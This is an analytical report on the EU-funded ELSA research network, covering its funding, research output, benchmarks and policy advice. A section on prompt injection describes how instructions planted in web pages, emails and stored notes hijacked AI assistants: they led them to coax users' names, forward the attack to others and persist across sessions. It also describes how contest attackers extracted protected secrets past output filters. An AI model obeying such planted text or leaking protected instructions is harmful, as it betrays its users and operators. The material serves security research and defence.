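# The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA): its record, influence and place in European AI safety

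## How ELSA was organised and funded, and how such networks have been judged

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) was a network of European universities, research institutes and companies that worked on making machine learning secure and safe. It ran from September 2022 to August 2026, funded mostly by the European Union. The CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken coordinated it, and Mario Fritz, a computer scientist at CISPA, led it throughout. ELSA had no laboratory of its own. Its researchers stayed with their employers, and the grant paid them to work on a common programme.

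ELSA grew directly out of the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network that machine-learning researchers founded in 2018. It also borrowed ELLIS's structure of cross-border research programmes, local research units, and a shared scheme for doctoral students and postdocs. ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022) lists ELSA's 26 founding members. Six were companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia and the car supplier Valeo, and the rest were public or non-profit research bodies such as the Max Planck Society, ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford. The members came from eight countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), and nine were in Italy.

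ELSA had three research programmes, covering technical robustness, privacy, and human agency and oversight (how people keep control of decisions that a machine helps to make). Members were to test the results in six areas: health, autonomous driving, robotics, cybersecurity, multimedia and document processing.

Security researchers usually start from a threat model, an explicit statement of what an attacker can do, know and want. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is attacking it. An AI safety institute, whatever it is now called, is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. ELSA was a research network with no official powers, so it was not an AI safety institute.

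### Where ten million euros went

The EU contributed about 7.5 million euros, and the United Kingdom and Switzerland a further 2.5 million. Over the three planned years, this averages about 128,000 euros a year for each of the 26 members. Very roughly, that pays for one and a half junior researchers, including university overheads.

The average is misleading, though, because the members did not share the money evenly. *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, a page on the Finnish research portal Research.fi, lists each member's EU contribution. CISPA received 3,430,875 of the 7,434,059 euros, or 46%. The other eighteen members with EU money each received between 75,000 and 532,291 euros over the whole project. They averaged about 74,000 a year, so a typical member could hire one person. The software firm Yooz and the Polytechnic University of Turin received the least, 25,000 a year each,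 which would cover part of a salary and some travel. The page gives no EU amount for the seven British and Swiss members. If they split their 2.5 million evenly, each had about 119,000 a year, but ELLIS published no breakdown.

CISPA, the coordinator, probably did not keep all of its share of the EU grant. ELSA ran two open calls for small companies and gave twelve of them 60,000 euros each. The total, 720,000 euros, is nearly a tenth of the grant but is not listed separately in the funding record, so it presumably passed through a member's budget, most likely CISPA's. The same may be true of the fund that paid for researchers' travel.

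In June 2025 the European Commission extended ELSA by twelve months. CISPA's notice of the decision, *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026* (Engel, 2025), mentions no new money, so the Commission probably let the members spend the existing grant more slowly. In 2009 it reported prolonging some earlier networks without new funding. If ELSA's extension worked the same way, the ten million euros covered four years instead of three, and the average falls to about 96,000 euros per member per year, or about 56,000 for the eighteen smaller recipients of EU money.

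### What kind of grant this was

A network of excellence falls awkwardly between a research institute and an ordinary project grant. An institute employs its own staff, and its director can move them from one problem to another, while a project grant pays a group of partners who separate once they have produced a stated result. The EU introduced networks of excellence in its research programme for 2002 to 2006, and the European Court of Auditors' *‘Networks of Excellence’ and ‘Integrated Projects’ in Community research policy* (2009) defines their purpose as the "substantial and lasting integration" of the partners' research. The scientific results were almost secondary to getting groups that had competed to plan together, exchange students and share facilities, and to continue after the funding ended.

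ELSA kept the name and the ambition but had a different legal form. The funding record lists it as a research and innovation action, the standard EU grant for collaborative research. The Commission chose it under a call for "pillars of the European AI lighthouse". The OECD's *Make the European Union the right place* describes the lighthouse as a distributed project that national AI centres and EU-funded networks were to build together. ELSA's members therefore had to do the research a project grant pays for and also build a community that would outlast the grant, on a budget that covered about one post for most members.

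### The objections, tried on ELSA

Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of ELSA, or of the EU's AI networks as a group. The best outside evidence on the format is the 2009 audit, which is old but thorough. The auditors visited 36 coordinators and participants in 14 projects, eight of them networks of excellence. They also surveyed 387 organisations, held round tables with 60 researchers, and analysed 399 reviews by independent experts, 101 of which concerned networks. The average network in that programme had about 30 partners and 7 million euros from the EU. ELSA was similar in size, with 26 members and 7.4 million euros, but its money was worth less after some twenty years of inflation.

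The auditors found that all the projects they visited had got organisations from different sectors and disciplines to work together, and 92% of ordinary participants in networks were satisfied with this collaboration. The networks were less successful at lasting integration. Most participants committed only a small part of their research capacity. Members refused to let the network's governing bodies decide how to use pooled resources, and in most cases the senior scientists named in the plan did not take part as promised.

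Spreading money thinly would plausibly lead to this. A network that funds one post at an organisation as large as the Max Planck Society (231,250 euros over the life of the project) or the French computing institute Inria (268,750 euros) has little influence over it.

ELSA's defenders can reasonably argue that its small sums gave the EU access to people it could never have hired for the same money. According to the project description, ELSA was connected to more than 337 ELLIS fellows and scholars, who held 113 grants from the European Research Council, the EU's main funder of individual scientists. But those scientists already had money, students and, through ELLIS, contact with each other, which makes it hard to judge additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened without the grant. If one of them wrote a good paper on privacy in 2024, ELSA may have caused it, improved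 it, or only been named in the acknowledgements.

The auditors had the same concern. In 12 of the 14 projects they assessed, the public bodies' own contribution was 30% to 80% lower than the costs the EU had reimbursed. They concluded that EU money might be replacing what the participants would have spent anyway. A grant like ELSA's cannot be checked this way because it has no matching contribution to inspect. The European Commission (2024) confirms that it pays 100% of the costs of research and innovation actions.

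One can still sort ELSA's activities by how plausible it is that the grant caused them. The grant most plausibly caused those with no other obvious sponsor. CORDIS's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, the network's first report to the Commission, describes two of these: a common platform for benchmarks (shared tests for comparing methods), in operation since June 2023, and the first call for small companies, which drew 81 applications for six places. These are the network's own statements, but they concern specific things whose existence can be checked.

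The figures for doctoral training are weaker evidence of ELSA's effect than they first appear. *ELSA*, a slide deck that Plamen Angelov of Lancaster University presented for the network, reports 3,200 registrations and 1,500 applicants for the shared doctoral and postdoctoral programme, over a third of them in ELSA's subjects. But the programme belonged to ELLIS and existed before ELSA did. Angelov does not report how many posts the grant paid for, or whether the share of applicants choosing security and safety rose after 2022, so the grant's contribution is unclear. The 2009 survey offers some general support for networks as a way of moving researchers between partners. In networks, 89% of participants were satisfied with the movement of research staff, against 64% in the EU's other large collaborative projects of the time.

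Coordination also takes money and effort, and the evidence on how much it took at ELSA is poor. The auditors held that a project becomes harder and more expensive to manage as partners join. They also found that 86% of network coordinators, but only 53% of other participants, said they had definitely understood how the new types of project differed. The EU's next research programme cut the average network to just under 20 partners. ELSA began with 26 and later grew to 41, with an executive board, three advisory boards and six work packages. The public funding record does not separate spending on management from spending on research. The coordinating institute, CISPA, received 46% of the EU money, but that figure includes its own science and probably the grants to small companies, so it is at most a loose upper limit on what coordination cost.

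The charge of **closed membership** has more merit. None of the founders came from a country that joined the EU in 2004 or later. ELSA added fifteen institutions in September 2025, eleven months before it was due to end, and *15 research institutions and universities join ELSA* (Engel, 2025) counts eleven ELLIS units among them. The new members extended the network to Austria, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Ukraine, but all of them were already attached to ELLIS, and the announcement mentions no money for them. Although outsiders could take part in ELSA's work through the open calls, the travel fund and the benchmark competitions, joining the network seems to have required an affiliation with ELLIS, which ELSA did not run. Whether that is a fault depends on one's priorities, since ELLIS selects for scientific quality and admitting everybody would have spread ELSA's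 money even more thinly.

The fourth complaint is **overlap**. The evidence for it is more recent and comes from *Ambiția UE în ceea ce privește inteligența artificială* (2024), the Romanian edition of the European Court of Auditors' Special Report 08/2024 on the EU's AI policy. The auditors examined Commission files, interviewed officials and surveyed all 27 national authorities for AI policy, of which 20 answered. They also sampled ten finished AI projects in the environment, smart mobility and industrial robotics, and visited the recipients of four. ELSA was not in the sample. It appears in an annex listing nine AI network grants totalling about 90 million euros, where its budget is the smallest except for a 2-million grant for coordinating the others. Its sister networks each had between 10.7 and 12 million, and three of them had "trustworthy" AI in their title or theme.

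The auditors found that nobody was in a position to know whether networks with similar titles had duplicated research. Several Commission departments and agencies managed AI research money, and no body coordinated projects when they were planned, carried out or assessed. The EU had paid for three separate efforts to classify types of AI, with no contact between them. The Commission had no performance targets specific to AI grants and did not track what they contributed to European AI as a whole. More importantly for ELSA, the EU's AI plans set no research priorities, and the Commission meant to coordinate national research agendas only through the networks of excellence, which was a large task for a consortium with ELSA's budget.

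The Commission did not accept all of this. It said that an industry partnership, the AI, Data and Robotics Association, helped to monitor and coordinate the projects funded through it, and that it had begun labelling AI work in its current research programme in finer detail. According to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024), the Commission rejected the call for AI-specific targets, arguing that the technology moves too fast for them to stay relevant. Robert Praas, an AI specialist at the Brussels think tank CEPS, sided with the auditors and guessed that the Commission lacked the staff to match its ambitions. The Commission has a point about the pace of the field, but without any AI-specific targets, an outsider cannot tell whether ELSA met expectations.

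### When the EU money stopped

The oldest objection to networks of excellence is that they collapse when the grant ends. None of the networks audited in 2009 had achieved self-sustaining research or partnerships. One had built a web portal and founded a school, then asked for and received a second phase of funding. Its members told the auditors that they could not keep the joint activities going once the funding ended.

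The Commission disputed the general verdict, saying that several networks had become self-sustaining, that those in information technology tended to do better than others, and that it could be too soon to judge. It also cited the expert reviews, according to which 59 of the 101 networks had fully restructured and integrated their activities. That figure and the auditors' finding can both be true, since partners may integrate thoroughly while they are funded and stop when the funding ends.

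ELSA's history fits the pattern quite well. In its first report, which covers the eighteen months to February 2024, half of the planned term, ELSA already asked for "at least one additional year", which it got. While ELSA was still running, Angelov's slides listed further bids: a proposal under review in the EU's research programme, another EU grant in negotiation, and an application to the German research ministry "in preparation".

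The German application evidently succeeded. A job advertisement, CISPA's *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI-Based Research Landscape Mapping, Retrieval Systems*, describes the European Lighthouse for Secure and Safe Intelligent Systems (ELSIS), which the ministry funds and Fritz coordinates. ELSIS builds on ELSA. It keeps close versions of the three research programmes, takes over the benchmarks, and has more than 40 associated institutions, about as many as ELSA had at the end. The researcher would build an automated map of European research on secure AI, including its gaps and collaborations, similar to the overview the auditors complained was missing. The advertisement gives no budget or start date, so it is unclear how ELSIS's funding compares with ELSA's, or whether there was a gap between the two projects.

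By the auditors' standard, ELSA did not last, because the collaboration still needs public money. That standard is arguably too strict for basic research, which almost never pays for itself and which universities do with public money anyway. A more forgiving test is whether a second funder, free to spend its money elsewhere, thought the network worth keeping. ELSA passes this test, but the funder is the German government and the coordinator is a German institute. Germany has an interest in keeping a European network's headquarters in Saarbrücken that Italy or Finland does not share.

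Some of the same people have also moved on to larger EU grants. CISPA lists Fritz among the lead researchers of ELLIOT, a four-year project to build open general-purpose AI models, with 25 million euros for 30 organisations. That is about 208,000 euros per organisation per year, more than twice ELSA's average. Angelov's slides list ELLIOT among the projects that ELSA helped to start. ELSA may have helped, but researchers of this standing tend to win grants with or without a network, and ELLIS had been bringing them together since 2018.

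On the whole, ELSA seems to have depended on grants and managed that dependence with some skill. The coordinator, the programme and apparently the membership list outlasted the EU funding. Members of the network with the web portal expected less of their own network to last. A harder test would be whether ELSA's members outside Germany keep contributing to the benchmarks and joint research without money from the German ministry. CISPA has not said which of the 40-odd associated institutions ELSIS pays.

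## What ELSA's research found and what its output figures show

ELSA's most visible output was papers. Its first report to the Commission, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, records more than 120 open-access publications by February 2024. Angelov's slides from April 2026 put the total at more than 200, with 80% in "top tier venues", and also give a figure of over 60 pieces of software. ELSIS has 14 public benchmarks covering ELSA's six application areas and large language models, according to CISPA's *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI-Based Research Landscape Mapping*. All these figures come from the network or its coordinator.

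The two paper counts are hard to reconcile. The first implies an average of nearly seven papers a month, but the increase since then averages about three, even though projects usually publish more towards the end, when the work is done. "More than 200" was probably a round number that nobody had updated for a while, though ELSA may have slowed down.

Even an exact count of papers couldn't show how many were written only because of ELSA, and the funding per paper suggests that other funders paid for much of the work. Ten million euros divided among 200 papers is 50,000 euros each, even if nothing was spent on benchmarks, travel, start-ups or management. That would pay one junior researcher for about seven months, and most machine-learning papers have several authors.

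The acknowledgements are consistent with this. Of eight papers that name ELSA's grant, number 101070617, five also name other funders, though the sample is small and not random. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024), ELSA supported one of many authors, and the others drew on about a dozen fellowships, foundations and research councils. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) credits ELSA with supporting three authors "in part", two of whom also had British funding. *Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks* (2024) credits ELSA with partial support for one author, who also had a European Research Council grant.

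Two of the remaining three papers name only ELSA as a funder but call its funding partial. The third, *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024), describes a competition on driving images as an ELSA initiative and names no other source of money. So the grant number on a paper shows that ELSA paid for at least part of the work, which may have been a few months of one person's salary.

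### Proofs about small changes

Image classifiers can fail after changes too faint for a person to notice. Researchers can test a defence against the attacks they know, but someone may then invent a better attack. Certified robustness avoids this by proving that no input change within a stated limit can alter the model's output. One way to get such a proof is randomized smoothing, which other researchers developed before ELSA existed. It works like this:

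1. Make many copies of an image, and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy.
2. Run the classifier on all the copies and take the majority class as the answer.
3. From the votes, calculate p, a lower bound on the probability that the classifier gives this class for a random noisy copy.
4. Calculate the certified radius, R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. If p is above one half, no change to the image smaller than R can alter the majority class.

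The size of a change here is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

The proof relies on the fact that when an attacker shifts an image by d, the distribution of its noisy copies shifts by the same amount, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap if d is small compared with σ. The worst case is a flat boundary between classes, perpendicular to the shift. Even then, the probability of the majority class falls only from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The calculation doesn't depend on the classifier's internals, so it works for any classifier.

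If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. An image 224 pixels square has 150,528 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change some 26,000 of them by one brightness step out of 255, in any pattern, without altering the answer. But turning a single black pixel white is a change of about 1.73, which is well outside the certificate.

The guarantee therefore covers a faint, carefully designed speckle, but not a sticker on a road sign, a rotated camera or fog. The majority class can be stable and still be wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, not to the original classifier. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it makes the classifier less accurate. The number of copies also matters because p is estimated from a sample. Even 100 unanimous votes support a p of only about 0.93 at 99.9% confidence.

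*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to explanations. An attribution method scores each pixel by how much it contributed to a classifier's decision, and a small change to the image can scramble these scores without changing the decision. Anani and colleagues labelled the top-scoring K% of pixels important and the rest unimportant, then repeated this on noisy copies of the image. They certified a pixel's label if it was the same in a large enough share of the copies (75% in most of their tests), and otherwise abstained. All certified pixels share one radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ), where τ is the required share. Earlier work had certified only a similarity score for the whole explanation.

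The researchers tested 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers. Two methods gave the best balance of stability and accuracy: RISE, which covers random parts of the image and measures the effect, and LRP, which traces the output back through the network's layers. Most methods that rely on the network's gradients had almost no certifiable pixels when applied to the raw image. Two of them looked very stable when applied to the network's last layer, but only because they drew nearly the same grid pattern every time, so their certified explanations explained nothing.

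The paper's claim that its certificates enable "reliable use in downstream tasks" seems too strong. The standard radius in the tests was 0.10, which on the scale used above lets an attacker change about 650 of the 150,528 values by one step. The 100 test images were also ones that two of the classifiers had already recognised with high confidence. The authors didn't need ELSA to bring them together, since they worked at CISPA and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, both in Saarbrücken, and two of them, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele, had published together in 2021.

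### Text that a model takes as an order

Such certificates do little to protect a chatbot that reads the web. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can mistake the material for instructions. Researchers already knew in 2022 that users could exploit this by typing commands that override the operator's. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an attacker could also hide instructions in a web page, email or file that somebody else's model later reads. This is called indirect prompt injection.

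The researchers built a mock assistant on two OpenAI models, including GPT-4, and gave it tools for searching, handling email and storing notes. They fed it material containing planted instructions. They also tested two real products, Microsoft's search chatbot Bing Chat and the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. The Bing Chat tests used web pages stored on the researchers' own computer.

The planted text often took control. Bing Chat generated its own small talk to try to coax a user into revealing his name. The mock assistant emailed the planted instructions to other people, so an attack could in principle spread like a computer worm. It also saved instructions in its notes, and they took control again in a later session. Copilot was harder to steer, and the attack was much less effective inside larger programs.

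Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates, which they argued is difficult in open-ended conversations, but they said their prompts often worked on the first attempt. This gap is tolerable in a security paper because a designer mainly needs to know that an attack is possible. The paper got attention outside the network, including, by CISPA's account, from Germany's federal security office. However, ELSA's share in the paper is doubtful, because it appeared in February 2023, less than six months after the grant began, and acknowledges only partial funding.

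Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) give the numbers that the earlier paper lacks, although for a simpler attack in which the user is the attacker. Their paper, *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, describes a contest in which teams had to stop a model from revealing a random six-character secret in its instructions. They could add instructions, filter the output with a program, and have a language model check it. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2.

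Of the 163 teams that registered, 39 submitted 72 defences, and the organisers accepted the 44 that left the model useful for other tasks. Attackers held 137,063 conversations with the defended models and broke every defence at least once. They extracted a secret in 4% of the conversations, but this is a poor estimate of an attack's chance of success, because teams reused the same openings many times and practised before playing for points. Longer conversations succeeded more often, with attackers sending four or more messages in 15% of the successful conversations and about 6% of the failed ones.

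The defenders had an unusually easy job, because they knew the exact string to protect and could write code to block it. Attackers got past the filters by having the model describe the secret in another form. A company that wants to stop a chatbot revealing anything about its other customers has a much vaguer task, and its filters would presumably do worse. The competition looks more like the product of a network than the explanation paper does, because it brought together ETH Zurich, CISPA and Microsoft. But ELSA shared the cost with the German research ministry and others, and the American funder Open Philanthropy paid for the prizes.

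Both studies are now dated, and their results shouldn't be read as describing current models. Prompt injection was still an open research problem in 2026. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (May 2026) reports substantial variation in how 13 models from six providers behaved, so the risk seems to depend a good deal on the model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026) examines attacks generated by software.

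Both 2026 studies use a test called AgentDojo. *AgentDojo* (2024) acknowledges the Swiss defence research body armasuisse and the Swiss National Science Foundation, but doesn't mention ELSA. Its first author, Edoardo Debenedetti of ETH Zurich, an ELSA member, was also first author of the competition paper, but the only visible sign that *AgentDojo* drew on ELSA's work is that it cites the injection paper and the competition.

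AgentDojo tests an agent in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace-chat systems. Its first version has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. The benchmark checks whether the attacker achieved their goal, such as moving money. A standard attack on GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded in roughly 46% of cases. Letting the agent use only the tools its task required cut the success rate to 7.5%, but in 17% of cases those tools were also enough to carry out the attack.

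### Who used the benchmarks

ELSA can more clearly take credit for its own benchmarks. One addresses how companies could have a model read their invoices without exposing their suppliers' details. *NeurIPS 2023 Competition* (Tobaben, Souibgui and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest on this problem organised by researchers from Helsinki, Barcelona, CISPA, Inria and Yooz. The data contained 336,842 questions and answers about 37,669 documents, split among ten simulated companies. Each company trained the model on its own invoices and shared only the resulting updates, a method called federated learning.

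In one track, teams had to cut the volume of these updates. The winners cut it by 99%, from about 45 gigabytes to 0.38, while their accuracy score fell from 0.89 to 0.86. The other track required differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one supplier's invoices can affect the trained model. A number, ε, sets how strict the limit is. Adding or removing a supplier can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance. At ε = 1 this factor is about 2.7, and the winners scored 0.59. At ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, a weak guarantee in the worst case, and they still scored only 0.62, so even a loose limit lowered accuracy considerably.

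By May 2024 the contest had 382 registrations and 494 downloads from 21 countries, but only 13 submissions in the first track and six in the second. Tobaben and colleagues attribute the low number of submissions to the skills and computing power required. The winners and runners-up came from the United States, Japan and India and had no connection to the organisers. Their participation is some of the best evidence that outsiders used ELSA's work. The driving-image competition drew nearly 100 entries. Its clearest result was that a simple addition to a large pretrained vision model beat more elaborate designs by a wide margin.

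Other researchers have published work based on the benchmarks. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes an entry in ELSA's contest on detecting malicious Android apps. Two papers from October 2026, after the EU grant had ended, use ELSA's health challenge, in which entrants generate artificial gene-activity data that should reveal nothing about the real patients behind them. *Auditing the Privacy of Synthetic Gene Expression Data* (2026) tests four data generators that the organisers released. *Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset* (2026) found that copying real values for the less variable genes badly leaked information about patients, and that replacing those values with random draws from a simple statistical model greatly reduced the leak. These users were researchers taking part in contests, so their work doesn't show that a hospital or a carmaker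 chose a safer system because of an ELSA benchmark.

### Thirteen winners, twelve companies

ELSA's most direct attempt to reach industry was two funding calls, which paid each winning small company 60,000 euros. CISPA's *Successful year for ELSA network* (2024) reports six winners in the first. Seven companies won the second and also got six months of help from ELSA's researchers. CISPA later counted twelve companies in total, not thirteen. One of the first six probably dropped out, since CISPA quotes Fritz as saying that the network had worked with five.

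CISPA's *Winners announced* (2025) lists the seven winners in the second group. Four worked in health, two in construction and one in field robotics. Three came from Lithuania, Poland and Slovenia, so the calls reached countries that had no founding member. The invitation was broad for a network about security and safety, covering financial technology, logistics and "Artificial Consciousness".

The grant's role is clearer here than for the papers, because these companies received a known sum for a stated period. The announcements came out before the work was finished and contain no results, so they don't show whether the companies' products became any safer. The 60,000 euros would pay for about eight months of a junior researcher's time.

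## What can be traced of ELSA's policy advice

Besides funding companies, ELSA tried to make AI safer by advising policymakers. Its members spoke to EU officials and sent evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry, and CISPA credits one of their papers with prompting a German agency to write a position paper. Officials hear much the same advice from many experts, so ELSA may have had no influence on a policy that matches its view.

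ELSA's policy advice can be graded as given, cited or adopted. Advice counts as given if a member delivered it to an official body, and as cited if an official document names it as a source. It counts as adopted only if the body changed a rule, a text or a decision and there is evidence that the advice was a reason. Most of ELSA's traceable advice was given but not cited or adopted. A parliamentary committee cited one submission, and the only claim of adoption comes from CISPA.

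### The law behind most of the advice

Much of the advice concerned the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. ELSA's research agenda, *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023), describes the four levels of risk in the Act, which was then still a proposal. The proposal banned some uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put strict duties on high-risk systems, such as medical devices and recruitment software. Users of chatbots and similar systems had to be told that they were dealing with a machine, and there were no new duties for other systems.

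Before selling high-risk AI systems, makers have to show that the systems meet requirements that include robustness against errors and deliberate attacks. ELSA argued that one of the biggest obstacles to compliance was a lack of AI technology secure enough to trust in real applications. That seems right, since the network's own work on certified robustness gives guarantees only against very faint changes to an image, far less than a carmaker would need.

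The final Act also covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, such as large language models. It classes the most capable as posing "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models.

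Article 50 requires companies to mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text so that software can detect the mark as reliably as is technically feasible. A voluntary code of practice is supposed to explain what this means.

Under the 2024 text, the duties on general-purpose models were to start in August 2025, and Article 50 and most of the high-risk rules in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, largely because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

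### Six items on a slide

Angelov's slides list six items under "Policy Impact", without dates, authors or the bodies that commissioned them. "Policy activity" would be a better heading, because none of the items records an effect.

| Item | Audience named on the slide | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Expert study on technical means for Article 50 | None, but intended for the code of practice | Probably given |
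| Talk on what AI developers could learn from cybersecurity | AI Office workshop on evaluating models with systemic risk | Given |
| Panel on "loss of control" | AI Office workshop on best practice in such evaluations | Given |
| Expert opinion on AI in science | An evidence review on the uptake of AI in EU science | Given |
| Joint research agenda of the EU's AI and robotics networks | None | Unclear |
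| Study with SaferAI on how AI affects cyber risk | None | Unclear |

The Article 50 study had the best chance of having an effect. Because the law requires only what is technically feasible, experts on feasibility have a large say in what companies must do. For example, if a watermark in text disappears when somebody rewords it, a code can't sensibly require it to survive. To show that the code adopted the study's advice, one would need a passage that follows a recommendation in the study, and preferably a citation or an earlier draft without that passage. Angelov points to none of these. He also calls the study "independent", which may mean that a member wrote it in a personal capacity. In that case, ELSA's contribution to it is as uncertain as its contribution to many of the papers.

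The two workshop appearances show that the AI Office, which oversees the most powerful models on the European market, thought ELSA's members worth hearing. The talk was subtitled "What Have We (Not) Learnt From Cybersecurity?", and its answer was probably the one in the 2023 agenda, where ELSA argued that security researchers had known for decades that systems are insecure if they mix data with instructions, as language models do. The panel was about loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer direct or stop an AI system. However, a workshop has many speakers, and officials rarely record which ones persuaded them.

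SaferAI is a French non-profit that works on managing AI risks. Its project with ELSA was an "uplift" study. Such studies usually compare what attackers can do with and without AI's help. Regulators could use the results directly when judging whether a model poses a systemic risk, but Angelov gives no findings and doesn't say whether any regulator received them.

The joint research agenda is a different kind of advice because it concerns what governments should fund. According to CISPA, the EU's networks of excellence drew it up together. ELSA also contributed to the agenda of the industry partnership, the AI, Data and Robotics Association. The researchers who gave this advice also stood to receive the money. ELSA's own agenda ends with a call for "decisive and sustained investment" in the field. That call may well have been right, but a funder should give more weight to the same advice from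 someone who would not be applying for the money.

Members also joined the advisory boards of SequoIA, a French research cluster, and a Swedish research centre on the cyber-resilience of AI systems. These posts probably gave them some influence over other researchers, but not over the law.

### Four footnotes in the House of Lords

The British case is easier to judge because the parliamentary committee published its sources. A House of Lords committee, in the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, opened an inquiry into large language models in 2023. Its call for evidence ran from July to September, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. Angelov, Fritz and Dmitry Kangin wrote ELSA's evidence, with contributions from three other members of its executive board, according to Lancaster University's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee inquiry*.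 They addressed two of the committee's six main questions: how the models would develop over the next three years, and what the greatest opportunities and risks were.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* in 2024, based on 41 expert witnesses and more than 900 pages of written evidence. The committee thought that the British government had moved too far towards "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". It wanted faster action on near-term dangers, including cyber attacks, terrorism, child abuse images and disinformation. ELSA had also chosen to concentrate on the "imminent risks of the current technology" in its August 2023 agenda, but the report's footnotes don't support the inference that ELSA influenced the committee's conclusion.

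The committee cited ELSA's evidence in four of its more than 430 footnotes, all of them in the chapter on how language models work and where they are heading. The footnotes support these statements:

- Models learn relationships between pieces of data and predict sequences.
- Developers adjust a model's parameters during training.
- Further training can improve a model's performance on specialised tasks.
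- Better ways of connecting models to tools, email and web search are on the way.

The first three are textbook material. In every case the committee also cited another source, such as Google, Microsoft, Meta or the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. It would very probably have written the same sentences if ELSA had sent nothing.

The chapter on risk doesn't cite ELSA. The committee drew its main finding there, that language models would mostly make existing crimes easier, from AI and security companies, regulators, the Alan Turing Institute and the government's own assessment. The complaint that the government had become preoccupied with safety came from the computer scientist Wendy Hall, among others.

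The most telling gap is in the passage on prompt injection. The committee relied on the security company NCC Group and the National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, and defined the attack as somebody entering a prompt that gets round a model's safety rules. This definition describes a user typing commands and leaves out the indirect attack, through web pages and emails, that Greshake and colleagues had described a year earlier. The committee therefore cited ELSA for the prediction that models would gain access to email and the web, but not for the danger that this access creates.

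Footnotes can understate influence. A committee member might have learned something from ELSA's evidence and then cited a witness who said it in person. But the same could be true of any of the roughly 120 submissions, so it is no reason to single out ELSA's. ELSA's evidence is fairly graded as "cited", and only for background. Even if the committee had adopted all of it, the decision would still have rested with the government, because a parliamentary committee can only recommend.

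### The German position paper

In January 2024, CISPA announced that the publication of Greshake and colleagues' paper had, among other consequences, led Germany's Federal Office for Information Security to write a detailed position paper on large language models. If so, this would be the clearest case of ELSA's advice being adopted. However, CISPA does not quote anyone from the office or cite any passage in the position paper to support this.

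A modest version of the claim, that the paper helped shape what the office wrote about this kind of attack, is quite plausible. The office advises German authorities on computer security, and the attack threatened anyone who connected a chatbot to their email. CISPA is a national research centre for computer security, so the office's officials probably knew about the paper early.

The office would probably have written about language models even without the research by Greshake and colleagues. ChatGPT had just brought the technology to the general public, which gave a national security office good reason to publish guidance. The title CISPA gives for the position paper, "Large AI language models - opportunities and risks for industry and authorities", also covers the whole technology and its benefits. If the paper cites Greshake and colleagues, their work belongs in the "cited" grade. Only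 the office could confirm that the research was its reason for writing the paper.

ELSA's part in this is even smaller, because its share in the paper is doubtful. The researchers also worked with a Saarbrücken company, sequire technology, so any influence on the German office should be credited at least as much to CISPA and that company as to ELSA.

### Who should write the standards

In its most pointed comment on the AI Act, ELSA questioned how the Act would work in practice. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Europe's standards organisations, which are private associations, write these standards with the help of industry and other experts. If the Commission accepts a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Many companies assess their own systems, while others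 need a certificate from an outside body, which may also be private.

In the agenda, ELSA observed that lawmakers were placing "considerable faith" in this arrangement although nobody knew whether it was effective or legitimate. A certificate might not show that a system is safe, and even if it did, a private committee might be deciding matters that belong to elected politicians, such as how much human oversight is enough when software helps choose who gets a job. The agenda refers to critics who think private standard-setting conflicts with democratic accountability, transparency and participation.

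The Lords inquiry provides a good case for standards. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard that it would be neither practical nor desirable for regulators themselves to evaluate every model and every use. Its survey of ten British regulators makes this plausible. The equality regulator had no specialists in AI governance and no data scientists, and the medicines regulator had the equivalent of one and a half specialists and two data scientists. With accredited standards, companies would know what good practice looks like and their customers would have some assurance. Auditors and regulators would have something definite to check, and it would be easier to decide who was liable when a product failed. The committee also wanted public bodies to require high standards from their suppliers.

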